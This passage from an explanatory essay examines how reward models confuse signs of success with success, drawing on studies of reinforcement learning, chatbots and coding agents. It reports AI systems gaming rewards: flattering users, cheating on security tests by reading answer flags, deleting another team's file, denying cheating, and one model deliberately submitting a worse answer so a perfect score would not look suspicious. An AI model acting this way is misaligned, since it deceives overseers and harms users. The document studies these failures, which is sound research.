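The analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, not how the agent learns. This omission hardly matters when the score depends on the action alone, since any training method that finds high-scoring actions will find the same ones. It matters much more when the score depends on results, because the agent's own decision theory then determines which action it chooses. Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes real reinforcement learning.

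On this analysis, designers who want the overseer to decide such questions should have it assign rewards before it makes new observations. This makes the reward less accurate, which may slow learning. The advice suits an overseer with sound causal judgement, but with a confounded reward model, a faulty calculation would determine the answers.

Many real scores depend on both the action and some early results. Suppose the company gives its predictor the result of a mid-term test, which equals 2C + 3U plus noise of variance 3, where C is practice and U is the tutor's conscientiousness. In the earlier numerical example, the weight on recaps then falls from 2 to 1. A unit of practice still adds 2 to the score, because it raises the test result. But if the AI tutor has a fixed amount of effort, recaps still raise the score more, because a unit of effort produces four of them. Practice raises it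 more only if the variance of the test's noise is below 1. Early results therefore help, but they have to be quite accurate to outweigh a sign that takes little effort to produce.

### The screening-off reply

Some evidentialists argue that the two theories agree if the agent knows enough about itself. Suppose a player feels a tickle in one finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once the player has checked for the tickle, the choice of boxes gives no further information about the million. The tickle screens off the choice from the contents, as the tainted food screened off one actor's illness from the other's. Taking both boxes then has the higher evidential and causal value.

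Real players have no such tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that rational ones have an equivalent. The predictor must be detecting something that also influences the choice, and in a rational person it must do so through beliefs and desires. A player who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore already has all the information the choice would provide.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give a formal version that doesn't depend on anyone's rationality. If X includes every direct cause of the action, then

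P(Y | X, do(a)) = P(Y | X, a).

With all the causes held fixed, whatever variation remains in the action is unrelated to anything else that could affect the outcome.

Critics of the tickle defence doubt that agents can know so much about their own motives. David Lewis replied to Eells that a partly rational agent may act on something besides beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong they are. The screening-off also has to be nearly complete, because with Newcomb's payoffs, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

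In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, the correlation between the agent's choice and the million fades as the agent becomes certain of its choice. An agent that initially favours one box grows more confident in it until the remaining correlation is too weak to justify the choice, and then it moves back towards taking both. It gets stuck almost, but not completely, sure of taking one box. Huttegger answers that the agent has no reason to stop thinking at that point, since any remaining correlation means it has more to learn about itself. If it continues until the correlation disappears, it takes both boxes. But Huttegger accepts that this can fail if the agent believes the predictor knows something about its choices that introspection can't reveal.

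For a reward model, the corresponding question is whether its input includes everything that influenced the response and might also affect the outcome. It can if a language model wrote the responses, because each response then depends only on the prompt and random sampling. Including the full prompt in the input is therefore enough. The pupil's unrecorded traits can influence the response only through what the prompt contains.

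Judging by results doesn't remove the problem in the company's original data, because the transcripts don't record how conscientious the human tutors were. The problem can also remain when the responses come from an AI system that had more information than the reward model. Suppose an AI tutor reads each pupil's file and writes long recaps mainly for pupils who revise on their own. A reward model without access to the file will attribute the effects of revision to the recaps.

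Even full knowledge of the causes can't separate the effects of features that always occur together, such as recaps and a review of mistakes.

### Trying actions and scoring what follows

Training on real results works because it amounts to an experiment. For each prompt, the policy draws a response at random from those it might give, much like flipping a coin to decide which human tutors write recaps. If recaps have no effect, sessions with and without them lead to the same average gain, so training doesn't systematically favour them, though a run of lucky sessions may still make them more common. If recaps take time away from teaching, gains will fall and training will discourage them.

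Rewarding results can also preserve a useless habit that accompanies a useful one. If a policy always writes a recap after reviewing its mistakes, and only the review helps, the reward will reinforce both. But the score still rises only when the outcome improves.

Schulte and Poupart argue that reinforcement learning is causal in this sense whenever the agent learns from its own interactions. They compare an athlete with a coach. An injury affects both whether the athlete shoots and how likely the shot is to score. The athlete knows about the injury and can learn how well shots work with and without it. A coach who doesn't know about it may see that shots often succeed without realising that players shoot mostly when healthy. The coach would then overestimate what an injured player would gain by shooting.

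In another example, a driving system learns from human demonstrations. Its records contain the speeds and positions of other cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human drivers also watched. The light influenced what the drivers did and indicated how dangerous the situation was, so the system may misjudge the effects of the drivers' actions.

Whether judging by results removes the problem depends mainly on the learner having the same information as whoever acted. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) calls this condition observation-equivalence. The paper also puts it slightly differently, saying that conditional probabilities may mislead when the learner couldn't itself carry out the policy that produced the data. Learning from one's own trials normally guarantees the condition, and other people's records sometimes meet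 it too. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned from records of games between masters, which was safe in this respect because the whole board is visible to everyone.

The company would need many pupils and a long time to run its own trials, because exam results arrive months after a session and a single session has little effect on them. It could use ratings at the end of each session instead, but the trials would then measure only what pupils like.

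### Imitating what succeeded

An easier way to learn from results is to collect records of past behaviour and imitate what preceded the good ones. Return-conditioned policies, such as Decision Transformer, do this. A model learns to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward, or return, that eventually followed. To use the model, an operator specifies a high return and carries out the predicted actions.

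*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this goes wrong when results depend partly on chance. In its simplest example, an agent has three actions, and the policy that collected the data chose each a third of the time. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles whose average rewards are negative. One of these gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5.

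Suppose the operator asks for a return of 1. In the data, two thirds of the records with that return come from the safe action and one third from the gamble. The policy therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

It could have had 1 every time. More data won't help, because the proportions in the data are already exact.

The error comes from selecting records by their outcome, which also selects for good luck. Among the records with a return of 1, the gamble always pays off, but no policy can make it always pay off. The data came from random choices, so there is no confounder. Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a goal only if selecting the records that reached the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's chance events.

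The remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict chance events. It then replaces each record's return with its group's average. In the gambling example, a group might contain all the records of one action, so a lucky gamble would be labelled −2.5 instead of 1. ESPER earned the full 1.0 on this task, compared with −0.02 for Decision Transformer at its best setting. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum was also 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and Decision Transformer scored 0.57. Training the return-conditioned policy on all five million frames of the 2048 records, instead of 5% of them, made no difference to its performance.

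*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. One action always gives a reward of 10, and another gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 always takes the second action, even though its average reward is only 1.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, disputes how general the failure is. Success conditioning means keeping the records that ended in success and imitating the actions in them. Developers of language models often do this by sampling many responses, keeping the good ones and training on those. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

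π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Here π₀ is the policy that produced the data, Q(s, a) is its chance of success after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is its overall chance of success from s. Actions that succeed more often than average become more probable, and the others less probable. Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success.

The new policy may barely raise the success rate, however. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, and the original policy chooses them equally often. The new policy chooses the better action 50.5% of the time, so its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement. In general, the relative improvement depends on how much success rates vary between the actions the original policy takes. A developer can detect this failure without new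 trials, because the new policy will be almost identical to the old one.

Russo argues that policies that rely on luck fail because their designers chose the wrong definition of success. Requiring a return above some threshold replaces the goal of a high average return with a different one. A faithful definition would mark each record as a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 100, this marks 10% of the safe choices and an average of 1% of the gambles as successes. If the original policy chose evenly between the two, its average return was 5.5. A policy that imitates the marked successes plays safe 10 times out of 11 and averages about 9.2, whereas one conditioned on a return of 100 averages 1.

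A threshold can still be useful. Russo simulates a choice between 100 options. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 and tend to give either very little or a lot, while the other reliably gives about 0.9. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable option faster than the faithful definition does. A very high threshold favours the volatile options, and performance falls below that of the original policy.

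In theory, this largely answers the objection about luck, though the guarantee assumes exact conditioning and unlimited data. It doesn't answer the objection about confounding, because Russo's original policy acts only on information that the records contain. Suppose half of a team's players are healthy and half are injured, and the records don't show which. Healthy players shoot 90% of the time and injured ones 10%. A healthy player's attack leads to a goal 70% of the time after a shot and 80% after a pass. For an injured player, the figures are 10% and 20%. Passing is better for both groups, but shots account for 71% of the successful attacks, compared with 50% of all attacks, so a learner that imitates the successes will shoot more often and score less.

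### World models that leave something out

A policy's own experience can also mislead it when its decisions rely on a model learned from that experience. A world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, so an agent can plan without trying every sequence. Predicting every detail of a scene takes a lot of computation, so designers often use partial models that predict, for example, only the reward. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, show that anything the policy reacted to becomes a confounder if the model leaves it out.

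In their example, an agent visits a forest and is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly costs 0.5, and running away earns nothing. The agent has learned to tell the bears apart, so it mostly hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies. Its world model predicts the reward from the actions alone, without the bear. For a plan to visit the forest and hug whatever is there, the two relevant quantities are

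P(r | hug) = Σ P(r | bear, hug) P(bear | hug)

P(r | do(hug)) = Σ P(r | bear, hug) P(bear).

As with the recaps, the formulas differ only in their weights. The true value of the plan is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. If 95% of the agent's past hugs went to teddies, the model will predict 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925.

The mistake reduces the agent's reward if it can instead stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Even perfect behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5 on average, but the model's prediction makes the forest look better than home. A good policy makes the problem worse, because the more reliably the agent avoids hugging grizzlies, the safer hugging looks in its records. Rezende and colleagues note that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

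Their solution is to give the model a variable that lies between what the agent observes and what it does. One option is the action the agent intended before random exploration changed it. If the agent intended to run but hugged instead, the bear was probably a grizzly, and the model can learn that such hugs go badly. The bear influences the final action only through the intention, so once the intention is known, the action gives no further information about the bear. With this change, planning led the agent to stay at home, while planning with the uncorrected model kept sending it to the forest. The agent also earned less with the uncorrected model in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, the corrected model correctly predicted that the agent would find food about half the time, while the uncorrected model overestimated the chance.

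Judging a policy by real results also doesn't ensure that it relies on the right cues. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025) trained three simulated agents, each on its own trials, to operate a door with a lever. The reward depended on the door's position, and a light indicated that position without affecting the reward. All three agents did about equally well until the light's behavior was changed. An agent without a world model earned 18.6 per episode under the original conditions, 17.6 with the light disabled and 9.6 with its signal reversed. An agent that planned with an ordinary world model earned 18.6, 17.0 and 1.3 under the same conditions. The third agent, whose world model represented causes explicitly, earned 19.1 with or without a working light. Relying on the light hadn't reduced the first two agents' rewards during training, so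 the training didn't discourage it.

### Environments that respond to the policy

An experiment on single actions can give the wrong answer if the environment responds to the policy as a whole. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars as an example. Suppose a company runs a trial in which a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which to expect, and the trial shows that careful driving is better overall. The company then makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers learn this, they cut in front of the cars more often, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

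Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose chosen actions are the best available given that the policy is in place. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. A full opaque box is worth 10, and the transparent box always adds 5. The average reward is therefore

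p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one, so a value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on taking both.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicts the action itself with 90% accuracy, even when the learner chooses at random, the learner's average winnings will approach $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. It will then learn to take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. Choosing at random no longer works as an experiment here, because the predictor has already responded to the random choice.

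Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller trying to avoid Death must choose between two cities. Death can predict the traveller's policy and picks each city with the same probability as the traveller. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't follow that policy, so its preferred city keeps changing.

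Learners that assign values to whole policies, instead of single actions, do find the policy that earns most in such environments, according to earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite. The difference between judging policies and judging single actions could also matter for a tutor. Pupils who know that every session ends with a recap may stop taking notes. A trial that adds or removes recaps at random wouldn't detect this, because pupils would take the same notes in both kinds of session. To measure the effect, the company would have to give some schools a tutor that always writes recaps and others a tutor that never does.

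## What trained policies have been seen to do

To recognise the recap tutor's failure in a real system, an observer has to know what the score predicts, what the policy does to raise it, and what happens to the outcome that matters. Observers usually lack information about the outcome, except in simulations, where they can check it at any time.

### Robots that score well and fail

Tien and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known formula for the true reward. The researchers generated attempts of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert policy, and used the formula to label the better attempt in each of 52,326 pairs. They fitted a reward model to these labels,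 then trained one policy on that model and another on the true reward for comparison.

| Task | Held-out pairs the reward model ranked correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. In Reacher, the policy that usually failed scored 45.0, and the one that usually succeeded scored 3.4. The problem was therefore in the reward model, not the training algorithm.

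The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but in the training attempts, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The arm could spin much faster than it had in those attempts, so even this small weight gave spinning a higher predicted reward than reaching the target.

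In Feeding, most attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The spoon's position does affect whether the patient gets fed, but the reward model extended this relation beyond the range where it holds, which is an extremal failure. Removing inputs that have no bearing on the true reward improved Reacher almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help Feeding, because the reward model's error there involved an input that does affect the true reward.

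In the experiment most like the recap tutor, the reward model couldn't observe the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts. When the reward model could observe the food, the policy succeeded in 97% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts even though it couldn't observe the food either, so only the reward model needed that information.

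The true reward supplied the labels for the main results, so a rater's mistakes can't explain them. In further tests, mistakes did make results worse, but so did having the simulated rater skip every pair in which both attempts were poor, which introduced no wrong labels. After that change, the reward model ranked held-out pairs at least as accurately as before, but the policy trained on it did far worse.

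The failure on Itch Scratching persisted despite more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs. A proper scratch requires contact, some movement since the last contact and limited force. The reward model's input contained everything needed to check these conditions, but the model never learned to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched. Some of these failures may therefore reflect the limits of small networks, though a larger network still could not locate hidden food.

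Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data. The policy performed even worse, because the penalty relied on another learned model, which the policy could also exploit.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta's chatbot lets users leave a heart, or "Love reaction", on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used hearts as a stand-in for satisfaction, partly because new users who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This association was adjusted for a few factors, such as how many prompts people wrote, but it doesn't show that getting users to leave more hearts would make them stay.

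The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given the conversation so far. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts. Its average prediction for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. They then trained three new versions with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts, and assigned users to them at random.

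| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The predicted chances of a heart are far above the real rate because the training data contained extra examples with hearts. On a fixed set of prompts, predictions rose by 18% and 33%. Live users' responses changed in the expected direction, but by somewhat less.

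Some of the new behaviour looks much like recapping. When a user greeted it, one retrained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight answered gibberish by saying goodbye repeatedly. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Han and colleagues traced the chatbot's early goodbyes to the training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The end of a conversation is a confounder because it prompts both the chatbot to say goodbye and the user to leave a heart. The reward model can read the conversation so far, but that only partly reveals whether the user is about to go. A chatbot that says goodbye to someone who has just arrived repeats the farewell without the satisfying conversation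 that came before it in the training data.

This explanation doesn't require users to have made a mistake, since a heart on a warm goodbye may be sincere. But the trial compared whole chatbots, so it can't isolate the effect of the extra goodbyes on the number of hearts. The retrained versions were also more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The cheerful tone could account for the entire increase, even if the goodbyes had no effect or reduced the number of hearts.

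The trial also didn't measure satisfaction. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the highest weight, but that score is another reward model's prediction. The heart predictor itself was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. The policy received more hearts and learned an empty habit, but we don't know whether users were better or worse off.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

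In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The model generally did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

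It's unclear how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models that differed only in their use of ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, and noted that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

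The failure also differs from the recap tutor's because agreeing with people probably does cause them to press thumbs-up. Even a reward model that correctly captured what causes approval would have rewarded flattery. The mistake was to treat approval as benefit. Nobody ran a trial that measured benefit, and OpenAI judged the update harmful from the behaviour it saw after release.

Signs of a good outcome may differ from the outcome itself partly because they appear sooner. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy being told to quit a job, rate the response highly, and regret quitting a month later.

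People who have worked on these systems disagree about whether such ratings are worth using. OpenAI thinks they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Advertisements that did attract more clicks

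A policy trained on predictions of user behaviour can also improve the actual behaviour. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta language model that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Its reward model predicts which of two wordings will have the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

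The training data was about 7 million pairs of wordings from advertisers who had tried several versions of the same advertisement, with the same image, title and target audience. Each wording had at least 2,000 views. If famous brands attract clicks whatever they write, and also employ copywriters who like short sentences, a predictor fitted to advertisements in general would attribute some of the famous brands' clicks to short sentences. Comparing wordings within one advertisement removes that error. Similarly, comparing two sessions by the same human tutor would remove the effect of conscientiousness, as long as the tutor was equally conscientious in both.

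The pairs are imperfect experiments because Meta's system tests the wordings and favours those that perform well, so two wordings may have reached somewhat different people. The design also doesn't separate the effects of features that copywriters tend to use together.

The reward model chose the better wording in only 57% of new pairs, where guessing would get 50%, but training AdLlama with it still helped. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

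By contrast, Tien and colleagues' reward models were right more than 90% of the time, yet the robots trained with them still failed. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because clicks are noisy and two wordings of an advertisement may be almost equally good. But accuracy on held-out pairs is evidently a poor predictor of what a policy will do with the reward.

AdLlama also had protections that a more autonomous policy would lack. With further training, its predicted reward kept rising while its text became irrelevant or repetitive, so Jiang and colleagues chose an earlier version using a second reward model and some human judgements. They also penalised length throughout. Advertisers had to select each suggestion before it could appear in an ad, which presumably kept out most of the absurd ones.

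Those advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their text. Since Meta's system can favour whichever variation performs best, the extra variations may have raised the click-through rate even if the average suggestion was no better. The whole arrangement attracted more clicks, but the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from better wording.

Advertisers ultimately want sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to make a convenient training signal. Ad wording that drew clicks from curious people with no intention of buying would count as a success in this trial.

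### Answers that look right

Raters who can't easily check an answer have to judge it partly by how it reads. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines language models trained on such judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It concludes that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

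The researchers tested this explanation by also training models on the true outcome. They rewarded question-answering models only for correct answers, and programming models only for programs that passed every test in a standard set. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering reward did not depend on explanations, so training did not push the models to write convincing ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

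Unlike most of the evidence from deployed systems, the comparison measures both approval and the outcome. It also shows that a rater's error can closely resemble a confounded prediction. Among ordinary answers, a clear and confident explanation is some evidence that the writer knows the subject, just as a recap was some evidence of a good tutor. Such an explanation leads the rater to approve the answer but doesn't make it correct.

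Newer models sometimes reason openly about how their work will look. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It chose its submission for the impression it would make, which goes beyond repeating a habit that happened to earn reward.

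### Agents and the marks of finished work

Programs, rather than human raters, usually grade AI agents that write software or test computer security. In many security exercises, the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a "flag", a secret string placed there as proof of entry. Someone who presents the flag has normally broken in, but an agent may be able to find it another way.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 security tasks. Under ordinary instructions, they passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. In the other passing runs, agents had cheated, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the flag from the files that ran the test. The researchers audited every run, so they measured the real outcome as well as the score. Stern warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%,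 but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more.

Ordinary software tests have a similar weakness. If people write a program in good faith, passing a few tests is strong evidence that it will work on other inputs. But a program that stores the expected outputs and returns them will pass the same tests and fail on any other inputs.

A faulty test is the natural explanation for much of this. The designers assumed that a flag or a passed test would go with real success; nobody fitted a predictor to old records and mistook a correlation for a cause. The difference affects the remedy, because designers can often repair a test by adding cases or cutting off the policy's internet access, but more data of the same kind doesn't remove confounding.

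In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The increase came from what the agents had read, with no further training, so an agent's tendency to cheat depends heavily on its circumstances.

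The most recent comparison of models is a reward-hacking test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the other extreme, with a rate of 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

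These rates cover much more than producing signs of success. Faisal explains that the test also counts tampering with the scorer, crossing forbidden boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. It really did free the space, so it achieved the measured result but caused harm. An agent that only reported freeing the space would be closer to the recap tutor.

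Low rates of cheating in one test don't guarantee good behaviour in another. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

It is hard to count how often policies cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that most studies rely on human inspection or on a language model as judge, and both can be unreliable. A convincing imitation of finished work may fool both the original test and the person or model checking it. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, though this measures only the use of planted shortcuts.

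Reports from everyday use are plentiful but much weaker evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 as reward hacking, 87 as faking metrics and 45 as tampering with tests, and a complaint can have several labels. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people rarely post about agents that did their job, so the collection can't show how common these behaviours are.

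### Policies that side with the grader

A policy trained on many different scores might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce it, which is more general than learning to produce any one sign. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking tutor would stop writing recaps after learning that the grader no longer rewarded them, whereas a tutor that writes them out of habit would continue.

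To change a model's beliefs, the researchers train it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about the grader's preferences. They don't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents also can't describe only the grader's preferences, because a model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users.

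The documents therefore give the grader and some other party, such as the developer, opposite preferences. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. If R is the share of runs in which a given behaviour appears, the researchers compare

R(grader favours it, developer opposes it) − R(grader opposes it, developer favours it).

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models, one trained to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

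They then studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Copy of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion and leadership prefers honesty | Promises broken if the preferences are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
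| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded completion as it had before reading any documents. It did so far less often after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred completion. The late copy could evidently keep its promises, but whether it did depended largely on what it believed would earn reward.

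Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average over training, though more in some evaluations than in others. When the invented documents instead set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. A growing readiness to believe such documents would therefore not easily explain the rise.

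This training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. Both sets lowered the early copy's rate of broken promises well below its starting point.

Reward-seeking doesn't require a confounded reward model. Where a program checks results thoroughly, a reward-seeker can do best by producing real results, and it may be impossible to distinguish from a model with the intended goal. The two behave differently where the check is weak, because a reward-seeker would then have reason to produce whatever signs it believed the grader looked for, including ones that training had never specifically rewarded.

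Learning to exploit weak checks seems to strengthen the tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward.

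## How to measure the reliance on signs

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, pairs of responses it did not see in training. This check can't reveal reliance on signs, because a sign predicts well until a policy starts producing it. For example, fresh sessions by the company's human tutors contain no recaps that an AI tutor wrote for reward.

Some benchmarks even give high scores to reward models that rely on signs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding surface features that predict a dataset's labels, and applies it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. On the safety questions, the odds that an answer was the preferred one were 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. Markdown headers helped predict the preferred answers to factual questions, and a didactic opening line did the same for maths. A reward model could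 therefore do well on the safety questions by recognising an apology, even if it could not recognise a dangerous request.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random, then treated each model in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. Accuracy may be a worse guide when confounding is the problem, because a confounder, unlike random label flips, shifts the score in the same direction every time.

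Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses would be an improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these are the only responses the reward model scores during reinforcement learning, and that they may differ a lot from those in benchmarks. But the new labels have to come from the real outcome. If they come from raters who like recaps, accuracy will stay high even though the pupils learn nothing extra.

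### Changing one attribute and watching the score

Anyone with access to a reward model can change its input and see how the score changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to estimate how much one attribute of a response, such as its length or sentiment, affects the score.

The naive approach is to compare averages. Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let R(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. The naive estimate is

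average R where W = 1 − average R where W = 0.

If sessions with recaps also tend to include more practice, this difference credits recaps with points that the score awards for practice. The average treatment effect avoids the problem:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

Here Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response with and without the attribute that differ in no other way. A counterfactual pair is two responses that come as close to this as possible. One can also average the effect separately over responses that originally had the attribute and responses that lacked it. The two averages may differ, for instance if deleting a recap lowers the score more than adding one raises it.

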